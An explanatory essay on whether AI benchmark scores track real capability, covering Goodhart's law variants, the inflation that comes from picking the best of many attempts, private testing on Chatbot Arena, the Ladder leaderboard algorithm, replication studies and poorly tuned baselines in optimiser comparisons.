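# Does progress on AI benchmarks track real capability? Goodhart's law in machine learning research

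## Benchmarks, research incentives and Goodhart's law

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program learns a task from examples. Since the late 1980s, its researchers have judged progress mostly by scores on shared benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare methods or models. A benchmark score is a proxy for capability, which is what a system can do across the situations people care about, including those no test contains. Goodhart's law, which began as an economist's remark about monetary policy, is the tendency of a measure to lose its link to what it measures once people optimise for it. Thousands of researchers have spent decades optimising for the same few benchmark scores, so one would expect the law to apply to them, but experts disagree about how badly it does.

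### What a benchmark consists of

MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, is a simple example. Researchers at Bell Labs introduced it in 1993, according to *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history of AI research that draws on interviews and publication counts. The task is to name the digit in a small grey image. The dataset holds 70,000 labelled images, split into a training set of 60,000 and a test set of 10,000. The metric is the share of test images that a program misreads, and the leaderboard ranks programs by that share, lowest first. A program that misreads 80 of the 10,000 test images has an error rate of 0.8 percent and ranks below one that misreads 60, which has an error rate of 0.6 percent.

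The test set must be kept separate because a program could score perfectly on the training images by memorizing them and still fail on new digits. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes the split as a promise that the learning algorithm will use only the training data while it fits the model. The promise applies only to the algorithm, so a researcher can still look at the test score, change the program and try again. Researchers do this constantly, since anyone can download the popular test sets.

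### How shared tests came to settle disputes

Speech recognition had a poor reputation in the early 1980s. John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, had written in 1969 that its appeal to funders resembled that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and the rule-based systems that followed did little to prove him wrong. According to Koch and Peterson, Allen Sears, a programme manager at DARPA (the research agency of the United States Department of Defense), proposed a way to measure what the funding produced in 1985. Teams would transcribe a recording they had never heard, the team with the most words right would get the grant, and all of them would have to share their methods. One speech researcher complained that it was like being back in first grade. The method was formally called the common task framework, and some participants called the contests bake-offs.

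The first contest, in 1987, was between a rule-based program from Carnegie Mellon University and a hidden Markov model from BBN Technologies, which used statistics to find the most likely sequence of words in a recording. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". To everyone's surprise, the statistical model won narrowly, and the next year it won by a wide margin against a larger field. The contests were scored by word accuracy, a crude metric that ignored how much each word mattered to its sentence. Comparing systems this way still settled an argument that years of theoretical debate had left open, and other branches of AI adopted the method. David Aha, then a graduate student, put a public collection of datasets online, and conferences began to run their own contests.

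ImageNet, which ran from 2010 to 2017, changed the field more than any other contest. Entrants wrote programs to identify what photographs showed. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet achieved an error rate more than ten percentage points lower than any other entry. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) treats that result as the widely acknowledged start of deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. Koch and Peterson call AlexNet nearly identical to a network from 1989, except that graphics cards had let its makers go from about 10,000 adjustable parameters to 60 million. The design was not new, but its success on a shared test made it more persuasive. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a contributor to *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), recalls a stigma around the approach and thinks acceptance might have taken many more years without a striking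 result on a test everyone understood.

Language models can attempt almost any task put to them in words, and they brought a different kind of benchmark, the suite, which averages many tests into one number. MMLU, the best known of the older suites, has 14,042 multiple-choice questions across dozens of subjects. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, point out that 303 of these questions are on chemistry and 1,763 on law. In a plain average over questions, law therefore counts almost six times as much as chemistry, and nobody has given a reason for this weighting.

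### Goodhart's remark and its four variants

Charles Goodhart, an adviser to the Bank of England, wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". His example was the relation between the quantity of money and the rest of the economy, which had looked stable until the authorities tried to use it to control the economy. The version most people now quote as the law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing in 1997 about the auditing of British universities.

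Goodhart's and Strathern's versions of the law make different claims. Goodhart's is about a relation between two quantities. The money figures may stay accurate even when they can no longer be used to predict anything. Strathern's is about the measure itself, drops the qualifier "tend to", and concerns people who know they are being judged. Goodhart's version fits benchmarks better. A model that answers 90 percent of a test's questions correctly has done so, whatever its makers did to get there, but it is uncertain whether that score still correlates with the things it used to correlate with.

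*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which a metric (M) can stop tracking the goal (G) it stands in for.

*Regressional* Goodhart requires only random error in the metric. If M = G + random error, choosing the highest M selects partly for quality and partly for luck. For instance, a network's accuracy depends somewhat on details of the code and on the random seed, the number that fixes its starting state. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, counts both among the ordinary sources of variation in AI experiments. If a team trains ten versions and publishes the best one, that version's score is partly due to luck. Every imperfect metric has this problem, but its severity depends on how the error is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a weak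 effect when the error follows a normal distribution. If the error instead follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that huge errors are more common than huge values of G, M and G are negatively correlated among the top values of M.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation carries a system outside the range in which anyone checked the relation between the measure and the goal. Suppose models have scored between 40 and 80 percent on a test, with better models scoring higher, and 3 percent of the test's official answers are wrong. A model can score above 97 percent only by reproducing some of those mistakes, so a higher score in that range is a sign of something other than skill. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) report in *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* that by the middle of 2026 the leading benchmarks had largely saturated, meaning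 that the best models score close to the maximum.

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when an intervention changes the relationship between the metric (M) and the goal (G). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example from language model training. Longer answers tend to be better because a writer with more to say needs more room, but a developer who selects for length gets longer answers that are no more informative. Manheim and Garrabrant's definition requires somebody to act on the system, so the example qualifies if the developer trains the model to write at length, but not if the developer only picks long answers from an existing set. Their own example is closer to benchmarks. A teacher who drills general test-taking skills raises marks on two tests at once, and afterwards a pupil's mark on one test predicts their mark on the other less well.

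*Adversarial* Goodhart involves a second party with different aims. Lotfi and colleagues cite evidence that a handful of companies tested models privately on a public leaderboard without disclosing it, and that the published rankings reflect the advantage this gave them. The companies wanted to top a leaderboard that its operators ran to find out which model was best. The four mechanisms often operate together, and this case involves both luck and strategy.

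### What people gain from a high score

Researchers put pressure on a metric only if they have a reason to, and in machine learning nearly everyone who can advance their careers gives them one. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes a field in which researchers justify a new algorithm largely by showing that it beats the state of the art, the best result so far, on a relevant benchmark. Koch and Peterson write that at the main conferences, beating the state of the art replaced theoretical novelty as the thing a paper had to have, though it was never enough on its own. Scores are also quick to check, which matters to reviewers with many papers to read. In *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) adds that there is a "complexity premium", in which reviewers take large models and elaborate training as signs of depth, and that this favours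 laboratories that can afford both.

A principal scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computation was the easiest option because it guaranteed some improvement in the score, while an intellectual breakthrough was never guaranteed. DARPA's managers had wanted a number so that they could account for their spending, and later funders have the same need. Investors look at scores too. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt describes chief executives reciting their company's MMLU result to shareholders. Businesses that want to buy access to a model can seldom try every candidate on their own work, but they can read the published scores for free.

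Most of these people have no use for a narrow claim. An error rate on handwritten digits interests people who work on reading handwritten digits, and judging it requires knowing the test. A claim about reasoning or intelligence requires no such knowledge and seems relevant to everyone's problem, so it gets repeated. Sühr and colleagues traced how the wording changed. MNIST and ImageNet were presented as datasets or databases for assessing accuracy. In 2020, MMLU was proposed as a measure of the knowledge a model picked up in training. By 2024, the paper introducing its successor, MMLU-Pro, described MMLU and two other suites as measures of "general intelligence", although the three tests had not changed and their creators had never made that claim.

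### The dispute over benchmark culture

Hardt defends benchmarking while accepting all the standard complaints he lists, including gaming, narrow research aims and poor transfer to the real world. He wants to explain why benchmarks worked anyway. According to statistical theory, researchers should have kept the test set locked away, but they put it on the internet. They could train models however they liked, and the test score was the only check. Hardt thinks these practices should have made the results worthless.

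One defence of benchmarks is that model rankings held even where the scores did not. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes such as frogs and trucks, and it ranks popular models in largely the same order as ImageNet. In a harder test, *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) used noisy web data to build a dataset as large as ImageNet and as different from it as they could manage, then trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order. This is good evidence that a decade of competition did not merely fit models to the peculiarities of one set of photographs. However, it covers only landmark designs in image classification, and is of little help in ranking models whose scores differ by a fraction of a point.

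Hardt himself doubts that the stability extends to language models. Developers train them on much of the internet, so one model may have seen material that prepares it for the test while a better model has not. In suites that combine several tasks into one ranking, adding weak models can also change which model leads, a problem familiar from voting theory. Suppose a suite ranks models by the sum of their places on three tasks, with the lowest total leading. Model A beats model B on two tasks and loses on the third, so A leads with 4 points to B's 5. Two weak models then join, coming last on the first two tasks but placing between B and A on the third. A's total rises to 6 while B's stays at 5, so B now leads, though neither A nor B has changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular suites can reorder the leaders, and that the more varied the tasks, the more sensitive the ranking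 is to such additions.

Critics object that researchers leave some methods untried. Koch and Peterson call the result an epistemic monoculture, by analogy with a farm that grows a single crop. Their estimates of publication rates from 1993 to 2018 show deep learning rising steeply from 2013 while other families of methods stayed level, and so lost share in a fast-growing field. They also note that earlier papers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which favored methods that learned from little data. Tables of accuracy alone replaced those plots and gave no credit for needing less data. Yet Koch and Peterson also credit the narrowing with the most dramatic progress AI has made, and they blame it partly on cheap graphics processors and the interests of large companies.

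Lotfi and colleagues argue that a field which rewards only current scores abandons too many ideas before anyone finds a use for them. They compare the way ideas find later uses to exaptation, the biologists' word for a trait that evolved for one purpose and later served another. One of their examples is the LSTM, a network for handling sequences, which appeared in 1997, drew little notice for a decade while rival methods did better on the tests, and later ran widely used voice assistants. An obvious objection is that every idea on their list survived. They concede that nobody can observe the innovations that were lost, and compare their argument to the case for protecting species whose value is unknown.

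The monoculture argument is therefore plausible but hard to test. The history of neural networks supports it only in part, because a benchmark revived them in 2012, and a lack of data and processing power was largely what had held them back until then. Hardt's evidence does not refute the argument, because it concerns the ranking of methods that people entered, not methods that nobody developed far enough to enter.

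### Rank, size of gain and usefulness elsewhere

Much of the disagreement over benchmarks comes from treating a score as the answer to one question when it is relevant to three. For example, a new method might score 84 percent on a test where the best earlier method, the baseline, scored 80.

The evidence from CIFAR-10 and ImageNot is about rank, meaning whether the new method is really the better of the two at this kind of task. Noise alone does limited harm to rankings, since under ordinary conditions the top scorer is still the most likely to be the best. Cramming and private testing do more harm because they help some entrants and not others.

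A method that scores four points higher on a benchmark may be better, but not necessarily by four points. Hardt writes that accuracies do not carry over from one dataset to another, even when the datasets are similar. Salaudeen and Hardt found that the designs that improved most over their predecessors on ImageNet also tended to improve most on ImageNot, but the gains on ImageNot could be half the size and still correlate strongly with those on ImageNet. Picking the best of many attempts inflates the published margin, even though the winner may well be the better method.

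Usefulness elsewhere is the hardest of the three to judge from a leaderboard. Models that do better on ImageNet generally do better on other image datasets, but those are also collections of labelled pictures with a scoring rule. Deployment, the use of a system in the setting it was built for, is different. Lotfi and colleagues note that the makers of vision benchmarks fixed the labels, camera type and picture conditions in advance, and that these choices later proved a bad match for robots. A method can keep its rank and its full four points on every such test and still make no difference in a warehouse where the lighting changes and half the objects are missing from every benchmark's labels.

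## How choosing the best score inflates it

Part of a four-point lead on a benchmark is usually luck. We can estimate how much luck to expect with the regressional model of Goodhart's law, in which a score is capability plus noise. Capability here means the average score an AI model would get over an endless supply of questions like those on the test. Noise is the part of the score that would change with another draw of questions or another random seed. We measure both relative to the average AI model, so that both centre on zero, and assume that they are independent and normally distributed.

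With normal quantities, the best estimate of one from another is a straight line. Its slope is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the one we observe. Noise has nothing to do with capability, so the covariance of capability and score is simply the variance of capability. The variance of the score is the variance of capability plus the variance of the noise. For a model that scores p, this gives:

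expected capability = p × var(capability) / (var(capability) + var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half, and models that score 6 points above the mean are really only 3 points above it on average. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, the regressional form of the law seems the easiest to overcome, because Bayes' rule can correct for it.

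If every score is equally noisy, the correction shrinks them all by the same fraction and the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose capability varies between models with a standard deviation of 3 points. Model A scores 6 points above average on a short test whose noise has a standard deviation of 4, and model B scores 4 points above average on a long test whose noise has a standard deviation of 1. A's expected capability is 6 × 9/25, or about 2.2 points above average, and B's is 4 × 9/10, or 3.6, so B is the better choice despite its lower score.

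### The best of many attempts

A model that gets 70 percent of a certain kind of question right will not score exactly 70 on every test of 500 such questions. Its score will typically deviate by the standard error, which is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2 points. If a developer tests 27 variants of a model, all with a true accuracy of 70 percent and independent errors, the best will score about 74, even though it is no better than the others. This is because the highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution is on average two standard deviations above the mean. With 10,000 questions, the standard error is under half a point, and the best variant will score about 70.9.

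| Equally good attempts | Average excess of the best, in standard errors | In points, 500 questions | In points, 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.2 | 0.7 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.1 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 6.6 | 1.5 |

Most of the inflation comes from the first few attempts. Going from 100 to 1,000 attempts adds only a point and a half on the shorter test.

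These figures are too high for most real cases, because variants of one model tend to fail on the same questions. An unlucky draw of questions lowers all their scores together, and this shared noise doesn't add to the inflation from picking the best. If the noise in any two variants' scores has correlation ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 cuts the 4 points to 2. Real variants also differ in quality, so picking the top scorer partly selects for a better model.

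A leaderboard picks a winner in the same way, except that the attempts come from different teams. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the inflation on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, using results for 173 models. They drew about 270 tasks at random, with repeats allowed, ranked the models again on those tasks, and measured how far the winner's score exceeded its score on all 500. They did this 5,000 times and rescaled the average excess to a 500-task test. Each draw used the same tasks for every model, so the estimate accounts for models failing the same tasks. The rescaled excess was 0.9 percentage points, and subtracting it lowers the two tied leaders from 79.2 to 78.3 percent.

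That correction is small, but new records are also set by small margins. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and 7 of those rises were smaller than the estimated inflation. Each of the two leaders came first in only about 30 percent of the random draws, and Xu and colleagues could not distinguish among the top 13 models. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. To test it, they picked each benchmark's winner on half of the tasks and scored it again on the other half. The first score differed from the second by an average of 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after it.

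### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard without a fixed set of questions. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the answer they prefer (Willison, 2025, *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*). A statistical method turns the votes into chess-style ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64 percent of the votes against the other model. Much of the noise in these ratings comes from the limited number of votes.

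In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited about 2 million of these votes, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that a few companies were privately testing many variants and could publish the best one without disclosing the other scores. They counted 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4, and 16 more on a separate vision leaderboard. Google had ten on the main leaderboard, and academic laboratories had none. The paper discloses that several members of the team worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the Arena.

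The team could not see the scores of Meta's variants, so the audit does not show how much Llama 4 gained. They estimated the general effect with a simulation and an experiment. The paper gives two figures for the simulated gain, about 100 points from ten variants and about 50 from twenty. They cannot both be right, since more variants should bring a larger gain. For the experiment, the team submitted the same model twice in March 2025 without telling the operators. The two copies were rated 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model were rated 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

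LMArena's operators objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the size of the simulated gain depended on a variance that Singh and colleagues had picked arbitrarily, and that the margins of error on the two identical copies overlapped. The second objection is correct but does not help the operators much, because ordinary noise is enough for selection to inflate a score. If the margins are the usual 95 percent intervals, each rating has a standard error of about 11 points, and two ratings of one model will differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. But a developer who publishes the higher of two such ratings still gains about 6 points on average without improving the model.

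LMArena estimated that luck adds about 11 points to the best score after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which scales down to about 10 points for 27 tests. A model with a 10-point lead wins about 51 percent of the votes against its rival. Few users would notice that difference, but it could move the model up a place or two on a leaderboard where four models are within 17 points of each other. LMArena added that the excess shrinks as new visitors vote. If a variant collects 3,000 votes before release and 9,000 after, all counted equally, a 10-point excess falls to about 2.5 points.

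The two sides also disagreed about fairness. LMArena said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any provider could test as many variants as the system had room for, and that helping developers find their best model is good. Singh and colleagues wanted a ban on withdrawing scores and a limit on private variants, for example three at a time. Instead, if a provider had tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena planned to mark the rating as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. Fresh votes remove the luck from a rating, but a company that can choose among 27 candidates still has an advantage over one that submits a single model.

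Some of what Singh and colleagues found has little to do with luck. They noted that the version on the leaderboard was not guaranteed to be the one the public could use, and cited press coverage of Llama 4. An accurate rating can therefore describe a model that customers cannot get. They also found that raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 percent increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from similar prompts, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. LMArena replied that this result does not show a gain in human votes, because ArenaHard has 500 items and uses a language model as its judge.

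### Adaptive reuse and the Ladder

The discussion so far assumes that the variants existed before anyone saw a score. In practice, a researcher uses one score to design the next attempt, which statisticians call adaptive reuse of the test set. One form of this is choosing hyperparameters (settings that training does not learn) by their effect on the test score, which *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes as common practice.

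*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how large the inflation can get with an attack that learns nothing from the training data. Suppose a competition hides the yes-or-no labels of 4,000 test items. The attacker submits 1,000 lists of random guesses and throws away every list that scores below 50 percent. For each item, the attacker then takes the majority vote of the remaining lists. Each of these lists is right slightly more often than chance on the test items, and the vote combines their advantages. By a rough calculation, the combined list would score about 61 percent, while the best single list of the 1,000 would score under 53. On new items, both would be right half the time.

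Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, limits what a competitor can learn from each submission:

1. The organiser chooses a step size, say one percentage point, and starts without a best score.
2. When a submission arrives, the organiser computes its error rate on the hidden labels.
3. If the error rate is lower than the best so far by more than one step, the organiser announces it, rounded to the nearest step, and it becomes the new best.
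4. Otherwise the organiser announces the old best again.

If the best error rate is 20 percent and someone submits a model with 19.5, the reply is 20, and the competitor learns only that the model did not improve on the best score by enough. A model with 18.7 gets the reply 19. The random lists in the attack would nearly all get the same reply, so the attacker could not pick out the lucky ones.

The proof depends on how little information the replies contain. An error rate can fall from 100 percent to zero in at most about 100 steps of one point, so no more than about 100 replies can contain anything new, regardless of the number of submissions. A short list of the records and when they occurred is therefore enough to reconstruct everything the competitor learned. This leaves few possible histories and few submissions that could result from them, which limits how well any submission can fit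 the accidents of the test set. For k submissions and n test items, Blum and Hardt proved that the announced best stays within roughly (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the true best. Under the ordinary method, their attack produces an error that grows with √(k/n). Multiplying the number of submissions by 100 makes √(k/n) ten times larger but hardly changes Blum and Hardt's bound.

Because the right step size is hard to guess, Blum and Hardt also wrote a version that sets it automatically, by requiring a submission to beat the old best by more than one standard error of the difference. They replayed 1,785 real submissions to a competition on the website Kaggle and got nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's, with a few swaps in the top ten. That competition had little overfitting to begin with, so the replay shows that the Ladder does no harm. The evidence that it protects against overfitting comes from the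 simulated attack. The method is weaker when a competitor opens several accounts, because the number of test items needed then grows in proportion to the number of accounts, as *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found.

Blum and Hardt also used the Ladder to explain why reusing a test set might do little harm even where nobody has implemented the algorithm. Researchers who use the test set only to check whether their latest model scores well above the previous best are in effect running the algorithm themselves.

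### The replications and the Kaggle study

Two studies from 2019 looked for the inflation that could occur in theory. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. They took new images from the same sources, gave human labellers the original instructions, and ran about a decade's worth of published models on the new test sets.

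Every model was less accurate on the new tests, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where the best model fell from 82.9 to 72.2 percent. The models' ranking barely changed. On ImageNet, the model that ranked first on the old test ranked third on the new one, the fourth-ranked model moved up to first, and AlexNet stayed 64th.

The newest models lost the least. They had the most years of tuning against the old test behind them, so they should have lost the most if that tuning had caused the drop. Each extra point on the old test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test. Recht and colleagues also ruled out chance in drawing the new images, which could explain only about one point of the drop. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

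They supported this with an experiment on how ImageNet's images were chosen. Workers had looked at grids of candidate pictures and selected those that showed a given object, and some pictures were selected more often than others. The team built three correctly labeled test sets from one pool of candidates. Models scored 2.1 points higher on the set with the most frequently selected pictures than on the original test, and 11.8 points lower on the set designed to match the original's selection rates. This detail of data cleaning therefore changed scores by 14 points, about the full range of scores among convolutional networks since AlexNet.

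Later work attributed much of the drop to statistical bias in how the team chose pictures. The team had estimated each picture's selection rate from a limited number of workers, so the estimates were noisy, and matching on them let in pictures whose rates were overestimated by chance. This is the regression effect again, in the choice of images instead of models. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, measured the rates again, corrected for the bias and found that only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained.

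Recht and colleagues conceded that they would have seen the same ranking and slope if tuning had inflated all the old scores by the same amount. Testing for that requires old and new items from exactly the same source, which Kaggle's competitions have. Kaggle randomly splits each test set into a public and a private part, shows competitors their scores on the public part during the contest, and uses the private part to decide the winner.

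Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. In the 34 competitions that used plain accuracy as the metric, the average gap between the two scores was mostly within 2 points and was negative about as often as positive, as chance would produce. The five competitions with larger gaps all had defects, such as a test set of about 100 items or a split that was not really random. Overfitting should be worst among the top 10 percent of submissions, but the gap there was at most about one point in the largest competitions, one of which had more than 35,000 submissions.

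The study's results are hard to reconcile with the fear that shared test sets become unreliable after a few thousand evaluations. But they do not show that reuse is harmless. The gaps were often larger than expected under a strict model of chance, especially among the leading submissions, and one point is more than the typical improvement from one record to the next on SWE-bench Verified.

### Why reuse did so little harm, and whether that still holds

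Researchers have proposed several explanations besides the implicit Ladder. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that image classifiers agree on far more images than their accuracies require, so testing a hundred of them causes less overfitting than testing a hundred independent models would. Another explanation is that ImageNet has 1,000 possible answers, which makes it harder for an attacker to learn the labels from the scores of random guesses. A third is that researchers had few models they could realistically have submitted, because most of them trained similar networks in similar ways on the same fixed training set. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) discusses a way to make this precise by counting the words needed to describe a model to an expert who knows the field but has learned nothing from the test. If a short description is enough, there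 were few models to choose from and little room to overfit. Recht and colleagues had little evidence for preferring one explanation to another.

The basic selection effect is the same for language models trained on web text. It comes from the limited number of test items, and Xu and colleagues point out that it persists on private benchmarks. Similarity between models probably still helps, since developers train on much of the same text. The number of possible answers helps less on a multiple-choice test with four options. Test sets have also become smaller in some fields. Roelofs and colleagues suggested 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum to guard against adaptive overfitting, and SWE-bench Verified has 500.

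The Ladder explanation is weaker for suites that report many scores. With a single score, researchers learn something only when they set a new record, which is rare. With many scores, a model that is mediocre overall can still set a record in coding, or for a user who cares twice as much about law as about mathematics. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) proved that the required number of test items grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions when there is one score, but with the square root when there are enough separate criteria. For a million submissions, the logarithm is about 14 and the square root is 1,000. A number of criteria proportional to the logarithm of the number of submissions is enough to produce the faster growth.

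Allouah and Duchi then attacked four language model suites. Each submission was a rule that sent some prompts to one existing model and the rest to another. They then combined the rules by majority vote, much as in Blum and Hardt's attack. When a suite revealed task-by-task results for each submission that no earlier one had matched on every task, in 95 percent of trials the attacker came first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones. When it revealed only new overall records, this happened in 49 percent of trials. The attack used 2,048 submissions on one suite and 32,768 on each of the others, far more than the 27 variants Meta tested. Allouah and Duchi do not establish how often the problem arises in ordinary development.

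The argument from short descriptions has a more basic problem with web data, because it assumes an expert who has learned nothing from the test and counts only the choices researchers made after the test existed. Text collected from the web after a benchmark's release can include the questions, the answers and years of discussion about both, and no short description of the training method covers all of that. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) notes that language models are easily large enough to memorise such material and that many studies have found signs of it. Kaggle's competitors had to infer the hidden labels from their scores, so their results are no guide to models whose training data contain the answers.

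## Unequal tuning and weak baselines

A new method can beat its baseline on a clean test, and not by luck, because its inventors spent longer looking for good settings. Anyone who trains a language model has to choose at least eight of these settings, called hyperparameters, and a bad choice can lower performance by more than a good method raises it. Researchers usually tune their own method carefully, but for the baseline they often copy settings from an earlier paper or try only a few.

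Suppose two methods are equally good, and each one's scores across settings are normally distributed with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 2. Researchers try 50 settings for the new method but only 5 for the baseline, and report the best score for each. On average, the best of 50 draws is 2.25 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 5 is 1.16 above it, so the new method scores about 74.5 and the baseline about 72.3, a gap of 2.2 points. If the researchers had run the baseline only once, at an average setting, the gap would be 4.5 points. Even a worse method that averaged 68 would reach about 72.5 with 50 trials, slightly above the baseline's 72.3.

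Fresh test questions would not expose this mistake, because some settings really are better than others, and the model that scored 74.5 would score about the same again. The mistake is crediting the method for that score, since the baseline would also have been expected to reach 74.5 with another 45 trials.

Researchers had found this pattern in several fields by 2020. In language modelling, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom reported in 2017 that the LSTM, then twenty years old, beat newer designs when properly tuned. In image generation, Lucic and colleagues found in 2018 that rival versions of one popular type of model scored about the same after enough tuning. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim concluded in 2020 that years of reported gains in metric learning, which trains networks to place similar images close together, had been marginal at best. On Atari games, an older algorithm called Rainbow caught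 up with a newer one called SimPLe after retuning.

### Claimed and measured speed-ups over AdamW

An optimiser is the algorithm that adjusts a network's parameters after each batch of training examples. AdamW has long been the default for language models, and a faster replacement would be worth a lot of money because training is so expensive. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026) lists ten proposed replacements. Eight were claimed to train twice as fast as AdamW, one 1.4 times as fast and one three times as fast. Few developers had switched, though the makers of the language model Kimi K2 used a variant of an optimiser called Muon. *Navigating LLM Valley* (Ranganath, 2026), a survey, notes that papers on optimisers differ so much in model size, data and tuning effort that it is hard to tell a better optimiser from a better-tuned one.

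In a study first released in September 2025, Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten alternatives. They trained models of 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. The amount of training text ranged from about 20 to 160 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter.

They tuned every optimiser in three phases. In the first, they started from settings close to those its inventors had published and varied one hyperparameter at a time over a grid. They kept a change if it lowered the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, by more than 0.003. They cycled through the hyperparameters until no change helped, and did this separately for six combinations of model size and data. In the second phase, they covered six more combinations but searched only the hyperparameters whose best value had shifted with scale. AdamW had four of these and Muon only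 one, the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. In the third phase, they fitted a formula to the best values and used it to predict settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter model, where a full search for every optimiser would have taken too much compute.

They measured an optimiser's speed-up as the amount of data AdamW would need to reach the same loss, divided by the amount the optimiser used. If Muon reaches a given loss after 10 billion tokens and AdamW would need 13 billion, the speed-up is 1.3.

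No optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The fastest, including Muon and Soap, are matrix-based, meaning that they transform the adjustments to a whole layer of the network together. AdamW and its close relatives scale the adjustment to each parameter separately. The matrix-based group was about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW on models up to 520 million parameters, while the tuned relatives of AdamW were less than 1.2 times as fast on average. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon and Soap were only about 1.1 times as fast, and the gain no longer carried over to other benchmarks. The model trained with AdamW on the most data averaged 67.15 percent across ten tests of reading and common sense, and the one trained with Muon averaged 66.98 percent.

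Most of the gap between the claimed and measured speed-ups came from a poorly tuned baseline. Several of the earlier papers had used AdamW with settings taken from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, including a peak learning rate of 0.0006. Wen and colleagues' search settled on 0.008 for their smallest model. On a model of about 100 million parameters, correcting the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast, which matches the speed-up reported for most of the new optimisers.

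Comparing two optimisers with identical settings is unfair when they work best with different ones. Weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training, worked best at about 0.6 for Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW, so any shared value is worse than ideal for at least one of them. Other comparisons were misleading because researchers stopped training early. The learning rate usually falls towards the end of training, and the two optimisers' loss curves can cross as it falls, changing which one has the lower loss.

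A baseline can be weak even when researchers have tried to tune it. The Sophia paper, which claimed a twofold speed-up, did tune AdamW's learning rate. But the software used did not shuffle the training data completely, and AdamW works best at a much lower rate when data is poorly shuffled. With proper shuffling, Wen and colleagues found no significant advantage for Sophia on models under half a billion parameters. They single out one earlier paper, on Soap, for tuning its baseline independently. It claimed a speed-up of 1.4, and they measured 1.2 to 1.3.

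A wrong setting can change the loss more than the choice of optimiser does. On the smallest amount of data, the 1.2-billion-parameter model finished with a loss of 2.905 under AdamW and 2.886 under Muon, a gap of 0.019. Switching off AdamW's weight decay raised its loss by 0.041, and doubling its batch size raised it by 0.023. Small differences in loss also turn into large differences in apparent speed. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that if loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05, lowering it by 2 percent takes about 40 percent more compute (0.02/0.05).

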